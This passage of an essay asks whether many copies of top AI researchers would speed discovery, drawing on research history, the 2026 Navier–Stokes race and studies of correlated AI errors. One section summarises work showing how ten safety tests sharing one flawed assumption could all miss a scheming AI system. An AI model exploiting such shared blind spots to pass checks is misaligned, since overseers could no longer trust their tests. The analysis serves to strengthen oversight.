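### Access to the newest results

Workplaces also differ in how early their staff hear about new findings. The First World War shows how much this can matter, because it suddenly cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its partners.

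Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage using lists of university scientists from around the world and papers in 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent. Scientists had probably not seen this work, rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism, because they continued to cite enemy papers from before the war.

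The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the enemy's best research with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on the other side's work, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

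The war disrupted science in many other ways, but most of them should have affected both groups. For example, Iaria and colleagues found no sign that the scientists who had depended on foreign research were more likely to die. The result also held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons.

Access to the very best work mattered most. Productivity fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers, ranked by later citations, as among those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Output, counted in papers, also fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-average productivity as among the others. Part of that gap exists because someone who writes ten papers can lose more papers than someone who writes one. Iaria and colleagues still take the gap as a sign that talent and new knowledge make each other more valuable.

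These scientists lost contact with whole countries, so the 30 percent doesn't estimate what a researcher would lose by leaving one good laboratory. Today most papers reach everyone online on the same day. The closest parallel to 1914 is the knowledge that frontier AI companies keep to themselves. An outstanding alignment researcher at a university, whether human or AI, cannot build on a company's unpublished experiments.

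A trained AI model also has no information about results that appeared after its training unless it looks them up. It can do this easily for published work, and it can read far more papers than a person can. But Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty now is recognising the frontier among millions of new papers each year. Faster reading alone does not solve this, because it takes judgement about what matters.

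### What Meta bought

AI companies behave as if star researchers will perform very well wherever they work. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was behind in AI and began recruiting its rivals' leading researchers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and few offers can have been that large, but the sums were extraordinary by the standards of any other science.

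A high price shows what a researcher is worth to one company with a lot of computing power. If a company is about to spend $10 billion on training models, knowing how to get the same results with 2 percent less is worth $200 million to it. The same knowledge is worth $20,000 to a university laboratory with a computing budget of $1 million.

Companies may also pay to weaken a rival, to learn how the rival works, or because everybody else is bidding. Wall Street investors were sceptical of such hires. Groysberg and colleagues found that a bank's share price fell by 0.74 percent on average when the bank announced hiring a star analyst.

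Meta's new unit has produced good results quickly. It released its first model, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, in April 2026 and an improved version in July. In October it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that they topped or matched the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a range of benchmarks that Meta published. A smaller model followed in November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that this model equals the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a widely used index of AI ability, at about a third of the cost.

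So a company that was well behind in mid-2025 had roughly caught up about 16 months later. This would be hard to explain if top researchers could do little outside the organisations where they made their names. The new staff also arrived in large numbers, often from the same few companies, so they resemble the analysts who moved with their teams more than those who moved alone.

But Meta changed more than its staff. Fried reports that it had spent heavily on computing as well as on researchers, and that it trained the Wonder models in Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta already owned a great many chips when it fell behind, so chips alone were probably not enough. But this one case can't separate the effect of the people from that of the computing power, because nobody knows how the earlier staff would have done with Prometheus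 or how the new staff would have done without it.

### Copying the whole team

Someone who favours copying can reasonably reply to most of this evidence that if a star depends on tools, notes and teammates, those can be copied too. With AI systems, all of these can be software. A company could duplicate the model, the programs it uses, the records of its past experiments and a dozen other agents that work with it, which no university has ever been able to do with a human laboratory.

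Analysts who moved with their colleagues kept up their performance, which supports the reply. A copy may have an easier time than they did, because it need not move. A new team of agents inside the same company has the same files and tools as the first, no old habits to unlearn and no resentful new colleagues. Studies of people who changed jobs probably overstate the difficulty for such a team. They apply better to a university or government institute that rents the same model without the company's internal code or its records of failed experiments.

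The copied records would still have gaps. A log of everything an agent did is much fuller than a chemist's notebook and would include the equivalent of the capacitor's position. But if the agent had put the capacitor in the right place by luck and never tried another, the log might not show that the position mattered. And while a surgeon keeps the benefit of a year's practice at a hospital without writing anything down, a model that does not change as it works loses whatever it learns on a project and does not record.

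A team also depends on things outside it, so moving together does not guarantee success. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 chosen colleagues to County NatWest, a British-owned firm that wanted to grow in America. Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars had left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. The new firm apparently lacked something they had needed at Drexel. This is a single case that began with a bankruptcy, so it does not outweigh the better average results for teams.

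Some of the knowledge a research team needs may lie outside any one team. Collins later argued that one important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole and that individuals only draw on it, according to Taber's review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). An example might be a field's current sense of which results are surprising and which kinds of evidence are convincing. Collins thought machines could not share in such knowledge. AI models have since learned a great deal of it from text, so his objection is weaker than it was in 2010. But a field's standards change as its members argue, so copies of a team would have to follow or join those arguments to stay up to date.

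Adding teams does not add outside information either. If a rival company keeps a discovery secret, a thousand teams know as little about it as one does. The copies may partly make up for the work they are missing by making and sharing their own discoveries, which the American biochemists of 1914 could not do. But the copies would all have started with the same knowledge.

The people around a good team are harder to copy than the team itself. If ten AI agents do excellent work because an experienced scientist steers them towards better problems, a company that copies the agents will also need more people with the same judgement, or an AI that can do the steering.

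## Would someone else have made the discovery anyway?

Even a perfect copy of a star and the star's team might only find what somebody else was about to find. Many sociologists of science think that once earlier work has made a discovery possible, somebody will soon make it. If they are right, other scientists would eventually make a star's discoveries without the star, and a copy of the star would only make them sooner. The studies of stars' deaths cannot show how much sooner, because they count papers and grants and do not track whether anybody made the discoveries that the dead star would have made.

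A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose *n* equally able researchers work independently on a problem. Nobody can solve it until certain earlier ideas exist, which takes *t* years. After that, each researcher has the same small chance λ of solving it in any given year. The average wait for a solution is roughly

wait = t + 1/(nλ).

If λ is 0.02 and the earlier ideas already exist, a lone researcher would need 50 years on average, and ten researchers would need 5. If one of the ten died, the other nine would need about 5.6 years, a delay of seven months. A hundred researchers would need only six months. So extra researchers can save years even when no single one is necessary.

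If the ideas a discovery depends on are still 20 years away, going from ten researchers to a hundred cuts the wait only from 25 years to 20.5, unless the new researchers can also supply those ideas.

### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist and do not depend on a single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that two scientists independently predicted Neptune's existence in 1846, and that different chemists liquefied oxygen within about a month of each other. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha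 Gray, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

Robert Merton, who also described the Matthew effect, called such cases "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half.

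*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a bolder claim that Merton had made two years earlier, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". He held that the discoveries needing a special explanation are "singletons", which only one person made.

Some of his best evidence concerned unpublished discoveries. The English scientist Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810, never published much of his work, and others later made many of the same discoveries. This is close to a natural experiment, because for other scientists it was as if Cavendish had never done the work. Rediscovery could take decades, though. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

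Merton also pointed out that scientists hurry to publish because they expect somebody else to publish first if they wait. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. It suggests that many singletons would have become multiples if the second scientist hadn't read the first one's paper and stopped.

### Merton's account of genius

Merton thought this view still left a role for genius. He argued that a scientific genius takes part in a great many multiples and so does alone what would otherwise take many lesser scientists. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes him as calling the genius "merely an efficient source of insight".

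Merton's example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber went through about 400 of Kelvin's 661 papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned others had made independently. Each of these discoveries would have happened without Kelvin, but it took 30 other people to make them all.

On this account, a copy of Kelvin would be worth many ordinary physicists, even though they could make all the same discoveries. We can't conclude that one Kelvin equals 30 scientists, because the 30 made other discoveries too, and some of those scientists, such as Helmholtz and Rayleigh, were stars themselves. We also can't tell from the figures what a second Kelvin would have added, since he might have pursued the same 32 discoveries.

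### Coincidence, selection and chance

Almost any discovery seems to have been made by several people if it is described broadly enough. Ogburn and Thomas noted that the steamboat had been claimed as the exclusive discovery of five men, including Robert Fulton. These men built different boats over about 25 years, and their inventions were the same only in that steam drove them all.

A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person also cannot show how common such discoveries are. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 from 1420 to 1901, about one every three years, but did not count the discoveries that only one person had made. Merton replied that somebody else would have made those too. This is hard to test, because finding a second discoverer would confirm the theory, while the absence of one could be explained by saying that the first discoverer forestalled the others. *Final Multiple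 Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the theory does not explain discoveries made by only one person and neglects discoverers' education, focus and passion.

Chance, which explains part of the inequality between careers, can also produce multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this argument in the late 1970s. Suppose there are 1,000 discoveries to be made and 1,000 scientists each make one at random, without knowing what the others are doing. If *m* is the average number of scientists per discovery (here 1), the share of discoveries that exactly *k* scientists make is about

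P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!.

About 368 of the discoveries would have one discoverer and 264 would have two or more, so roughly 42 percent of the discoveries made would be multiples. Simonton found that this kind of formula fits the historical lists well, with many pairs, fewer triplets and very few larger groups. But in the same model, another 368 discoveries are never made. So there can be a long list of multiples even if many discoveries are not inevitable.

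More recent estimates of how often multiples happen are low. The economist Matt Clancy compared several attempts to measure this and tentatively put the rate of simultaneous scientific discovery at 2 to 3 percent, (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports. He put the chance that somebody would reinvent a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8 percent. If that chance stayed constant, half of all inventions would go more than 80 years without being reinvented.

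These figures probably understate how replaceable discoverers are, because people rarely reinvent something they can read about or buy, and a scientist who loses a race may abandon the project without telling anyone. But if someone else had been only months behind on most discoveries, more than 2 or 3 percent of them should have been made twice. The evidence fits the view that somebody else would usually have made the discovery, but often only years or decades later.

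### The Navier–Stokes race

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of AI agents, running a new internal model, to work on every open prize problem. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

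Nearly 100 agents first found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, which uses an outside force, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

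The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released AI-assisted proofs that several related equations, including Euler's, can blow up under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that in November the two went further than OpenAI and proved that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force.

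The result followed more than a decade of earlier progress. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the change in opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that a fluid obeying the Euler equations could blow up inside a cylinder. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in Madrid, then developed an unusual method of stacking infinitely many layers of flow that blow up only in combination. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed an outside force that was not smooth. The main remaining step was to make that force smooth. According to Quanta, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the Madrid pair's work.

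By the summer of 2026, the problem looked close to being solved. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) described a race between humans and AI. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) reported that experts now widely expected a blowup and that proving one soon looked "very feasible". Buckmaster had just made public that OpenAI said it had a proof, so this was not quite a blind prediction.

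### Did OpenAI have a head start?

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's result was not independent. He says that almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth outside force, so hearing that OpenAI had done so was "a bright red flag". He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked twice whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer to that question. In September he said he was accusing nobody and called for an independent investigation. By mid-October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) had reported him saying that the model had "ripped off" his work.

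OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. At first the company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. That period includes the pair's breakthrough on 15 August but not their earlier attempts.

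The use of an outside force is weak evidence of copying. The official problem includes versions with a force, OpenAI says it tried all the versions, and its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the Madrid papers. But even on OpenAI's own account, the two efforts were not fully independent, since the company began its multimillion-dollar search because of a rumour about the other team. The rumour did not contain a method, but it suggested that such problems had become solvable.

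### Shared ideas as an input

The agents' success therefore depended partly on ideas that people had published. Ten thousand agents can use a published idea as easily as one can, but somebody has to have the idea and share it first. Alpöge's November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced with an internal AI model, may also have depended on published ideas. Tao thinks, from a very early analysis, that it draws on the full range of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and results that links number theory to other fields.

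Races like this could lead researchers to share fewer ideas. Live Science quotes Tao as warning that mathematicians may stop telling others about promising directions if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort.

The Navier–Stokes case cannot settle whether discoveries in general are inevitable, because the problem was among the most famous in mathematics and far more people were ready to work on it than on most problems. The case also gives mixed evidence about individuals. It seems that someone else would soon have taken the last step, but the Madrid method departed radically from what most experts were doing and might have taken much longer to appear without Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof, however, followed a more conventional route, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and mathematicians then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Perhaps somebody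 would have found a blowup without the Madrid method, only later.

### A younger field

Alignment has much less groundwork to build on than the Navier–Stokes problem had. That problem had an exact official statement, and a computer could check any proposed proof. Alignment researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution for systems much more capable than people. Their experimental work has better foundations, so several groups are likely to be close to the next result there, and copies of top researchers would produce it sooner. Aligning much more capable systems may require an idea like Martínez-Zoroa's. Copies would help with that only if they could produce such ideas themselves, and they might need several, each depending on the last.

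A young field also has fewer people who could make any given discovery, so each person matters more. In the model at the start of this section, adding a third researcher to a problem that two people are working on brings the discovery forward by more than eight years on average, while adding one to a group of a hundred brings it forward by about two days. Delay also matters more in alignment than in most of mathematics. The 46-year wait for Ohm's law did little harm, but a method for controlling superintelligent AI would be of little use if it arrived years after the AI.

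## Would many copies of one researcher add up?

A large group tends to make a discovery sooner than a small one if its members' chances of success are independent. Copies of one researcher start with the same knowledge and hunches, so when one copy misses an idea, the others may well miss it too. The fourth step of the copying argument, that further copies add new work instead of repeating earlier work, therefore depends on how much the copies differ and what they are working on.

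### Why researchers might not "stack"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with alignment, has argued that gifted alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observed that whenever somebody arrived with enough vision to lead research, that person started in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders, gained nothing from each other's programmes, and a third leader's arrival did not speed up either of them.

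A leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem the same way. Soares guessed that with their help and good support staff, the leader might go about twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work in a single direction, and had failed.

His explanation is that there are a great many possible approaches and very few people with an intuition about which to follow, so two such people rarely choose the same approach. In the simplest version of his argument, every leader's vision would succeed after 30 years of work, so adding a hundred leaders would not bring the solution any sooner.

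Other researchers objected that nobody knows how long each approach will take, so trying more of them improves the odds of finding a quick one. Many approaches probably lead nowhere, and someone has to try them to find out. Others blamed the field's culture, which rewarded people with more admiration for inventing their own framework than for extending someone else's. If that is right, the researchers' efforts failed to add up more because of incentives than because of the problem itself. Soares's evidence can't settle the matter, because it consists of his impressions of a few people in what was then a tiny field.

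According to Soares, leaders lack people who share their vision, and a copy would share it completely. Soares remarks that Napoleon could easily have won his wars by being everywhere at once, but never found generals with the same spark. A thousand copies of a leading alignment researcher could work on that researcher's programme without arguing about its premises. But if the premises were wrong, all thousand would be wrong, and nobody would have advanced any other programme.

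### Nine paths or a thousand copies

A simple model allows a comparison between different researchers and copies. Suppose each path to a solution takes between 10 and 50 years, every length in that range is equally likely, and nobody can tell beforehand which paths are short. One researcher then needs 30 years on average. If *n* researchers follow *n* unrelated paths, the expected time until the first of them succeeds is

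10 + 40/(n + 1).

The formula holds because *n* random points divide a line into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the shortest path is on average one stretch above the minimum. Four researchers would take 18 years on average, nine would take 14, and 99 would take 10.4, but adding more would never bring the time below 10 years.

If a thousand copies of one researcher all follow the same path, they are no more likely than one copy to find a short one, so they can save time only by dividing the work. If they can split half of it, the average time falls from 30 years to about 15, which is the twofold speedup that Soares thought possible with good support. Nine different researchers working without help would take slightly less time than that. But if the copies can split nine tenths of the work, the average falls to about 3 years, far less than the unaided researchers would need.

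A company could also copy several people. If it made about 111 copies of each of nine different leaders, and half of the work were divisible, the expected time would be about 7 years, less than half the time needed by the same number of copies of one leader. So the model supports copying several researchers rather than only the best one, unless that researcher's path is known to be much shorter than everyone else's.

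### Steps that have to wait

Serial time is time that extra workers cannot shorten, because each step depends on the one before. Soares gives an example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces that extra people cannot speed up. Enough researchers could finish the 900 person-years in five years, but they would still have to wait another 20 years for the rest.

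Soares thinks that observing how existing AI models behave is fairly easy to divide among researchers, while finding the right concepts for a theory of minds mostly has to be done one step after another. He compares the latter to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of solitary rethinking. He adds that in some fields, a new generation had to grow up with a theory before anyone could see its flaws.

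The figures in the example are invented, and critics doubt the comparison with physics. Machine learning has advanced mostly through repeated trial and error, without decades of conceptual groundwork, and alignment may be similar. If so, only a small share of the work has to be done in sequence, and copies would help a great deal.

An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would finish serial thinking sooner, but this gain comes from the speed of each copy, not the number of copies. Experiments are harder to speed up. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run finish sooner.

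Trammell, an economist, proposes that either the amount of labour or the technology for dividing that labour and combining the results limits useful research effort, depending on which is scarcer. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers could not do it in ten minutes, however many there were, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again. An accurate simulator of the production line, which someone would first have to build, would let them test many changes at once. Better tools can therefore shrink the share of the work that has to be done in sequence.

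### How many opinions is a thousand copies?

Researchers also have to make judgements, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion or a new model is safe to release. A company might put such a question to *n* copies and average their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, the whole panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. The correlation is 0 when the copies' errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 when they all make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent opinions. With 0.1, they are worth about ten. However large *n* grows, the panel never exceeds 1/*r*, so going from a thousand copies to a million would add almost nothing.

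The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each judgement has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* judgements whose errors have correlation *r* has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of *m* independent judgements has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judgements equivalent to the *n* correlated ones.

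Measured correlations between AI models' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected average of less than one if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the models had kept the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

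Human panels did better on three sets of such questions, where they were worth four to six independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison may overstate the humans' advantage, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But the models were worth only about two votes on another test whose correct answers did not depend on a poll.

The gap seems to be wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' predictions on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. By Kish's formula, a group of forecasters as alike as those models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, however large the group, while a large human crowd would be equivalent to between three and ten.

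Copies of a single model should be even more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how varied the answers were in teams of up to 30 copies of small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 copies that debated each other were only as varied as those of about 1.2 independent agents. On open-ended mathematics problems, 30 copies that only reconsidered their own work were as varied as about six independent agents, but this dropped to 1.8 when they could read each other's answers.

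Copies can agree because they are all right, so variety alone is a poor guide to errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna also checked whether the copies were right and wrong on the same questions. By this measure too, adding copies soon stopped adding independent evidence. Debate used far more computing than having each copy reconsider alone, but it did not make the teams noticeably more accurate.

All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. Better models will make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be more widely shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a larger version of the same model produced less varied teams.

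### Copies that work on different things

A company would not normally give a thousand researchers the same question, a point raised in an online discussion of *rebooting the singularity*. That post is about a paper defending the idea that AI systems able to do AI research could set off very rapid progress. The paper assumed that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers has the same effect as doubling their number. A commenter objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, "while each AI is an identical clone", and that doubling a model's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good.

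The post's author, who had written the paper with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, replied that the comparison was wrong because copies of a researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, rather than all trying to improve the answer to one. The author then imagined that a leading AI company could either use a machine to make *n* copies of Ava, one of its talented engineers, or hire *n* more engineers. The copies would start with no new training or ideas, but they could retrain and have new ideas later, as engineers do. The new hires would come from a limited pool of talent, so their average quality would fall as the company hired more people.

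The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava might increase output almost in proportion to their number, but argued that a large company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" where no one would challenge her blind spots. The commenter added that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement rather than through a single genius.

Both have a point, because they have different kinds of work in mind. Kish's formula applies when several copies answer the same question, as in checking and forecasting. But if a thousand programs need repair, a thousand copies of Ava can each fix one, and it does not matter that they think alike. The same is true of running a long list of planned experiments.

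Searching for a new idea falls between these cases. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so one success in a thousand attempts is enough. The copies' similarity matters only because they may all try the same few ideas. Without a reliable check, somebody also has to recognise the good idea among the thousand, and Kish's formula applies again if copies of the same researcher judge the ideas.

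Copies of Ava would share her judgement about how to divide up the work. If each copy picks the project that looks most promising, they may all pick the same one. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have shown a similar tendency to converge. A manager can assign the projects instead, but if the manager is another copy of Ava, the assignments will leave out whatever she tends to overlook.

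### When shared errors add up

Giving the copies separate tasks does not remove the problem if somebody later has to combine their results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conclusions of AI-generated research will be more correlated than those of human research, because the agents share weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and training methods. A flaw in how the company trained the model could affect every study the copies produce.

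They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would make scheming very unlikely. But the papers might all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is false, all ten could be wrong.

Suppose a scheming system has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. Now suppose the tests all depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that none of them can detect scheming if that assumption is false. The system would then pass all ten more than 10 percent of the time, and running a hundred such tests would barely reduce the risk.

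Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues list shared methods and the common biases of human reviewers as further sources of correlation, which would affect both human and AI research. They give reasons to expect AI research to be worse in this respect but do not measure the difference. The results from judging and forecasting also suggest that it is worse, though answering short questions is very different from designing a study.

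### Making the copies differ

The easiest remedy is to give each copy different instructions. Kohli did not test this, but found that changing the instructions or settings for the whole panel did almost nothing to make the judges' errors less alike. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding more randomness to the output all left the panel worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that slightly, to 1.9.

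Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested groups of agents that voted on school mathematics and science questions. Giving the agents different personas raised accuracy by about one to six percentage points, but two agents with different personas still scored lower than 16 with the same one. Yang and colleagues report that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones, but they count differences in the underlying model and tools as diversity, as well as differences in instructions. The agents were small, older models, and a typical one solved only about half of the mathematics problems alone. Different instructions probably help less when a model already gets nearly everything right.

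Instructions may be more useful for directing a search than for improving judgement. A company can tell one copy to prove a conjecture and another to disprove it, as OpenAI did with its agents in the Navier–Stokes race. Each copy then has to explore a possibility it might otherwise have ignored, even if they would all judge the result the same way.

Using models from different companies makes a larger difference in some tests. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed three models, the maximum number of independent agents a team could be equivalent to rose from 1.2–1.8, depending on the task, to 1.8–2.9. None of their changes to how the copies communicated raised the limit in this way. For Kohli's judges, however, the company hardly mattered. The average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and each of the three most similar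 pairs consisted of models from different companies. These companies probably train on much of the same text.

A more independent checker is also not necessarily a better one. If two checkers each wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they both accept the same false claim with a probability of

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With *p* at 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both checkers accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering *p* to 15 percent while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share to 6.8 percent. A company that replaced a good checker with a worse one for the sake of variety could easily end up accepting more false claims.

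Real models show a similar pattern. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families by reading signs of truth or falsehood from their internal computations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the computations, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent even though the correlation fell.

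The most ambitious remedy is to train each copy differently. Trammell agrees that AI teams are now much less diverse than human ones, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But neural networks are easier to change than human brains, so he expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than any human team. There is little evidence for this yet. Training a model to think differently could also make it think worse, and once the differences are large, the company has a staff of different researchers, like the nine leaders in the model of paths, rather than copies of its best one.

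### The cost of working together

Even researchers who complement each other spend time keeping each other informed. A group of 10 people has 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of 1,000 has almost 500,000. Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into teams, but information then gets lost between the teams.

Trammell expects copies to work together much more easily than human researchers do. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know about a project, while a new employee may need months to catch up. Copies are also unlikely to leave and found a competitor. He expects a large one-time gain in how many researchers can usefully work together, but thinks there would still be a limit, because a million copies would have to avoid duplicating work and take account of each other's results.

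Easy communication can also make copies too similar, as it did in the mathematics debates. A company might do better to let groups of copies work separately at first and compare results later. OpenAI organised its Navier–Stokes agents roughly like this. Their success shows that thousands of similar agents can work together on a hard problem when they have an exact goal and a reliable way to check the answer. But nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof almost as quickly as 10,000. Trammell proposes testing where extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and measuring each group's progress.

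## What have experiments with teams of identical AI researchers found?

Two experiments in 2026 had several instances of one AI model work on the same alignment problem and compared their results with those of human researchers. Both came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and used the company's Claude models. They come closer to testing the copying argument than any study of human scientists can, because the workers were identical. On tasks that a computer could score, the copies beat the human researchers.

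### Nine copies and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but nobody can run that experiment yet. Researchers therefore use a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the advanced AI. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. At worst, the strong model learns to repeat the mistakes. Ideally, it learns the intended task despite them and does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

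The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the best possible score is 80 percent. If the strong model gets 65 percent right after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25.

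In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then tried the same problem. Each had its own workspace and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The copies posted their findings on a shared forum and exchanged code. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of work.

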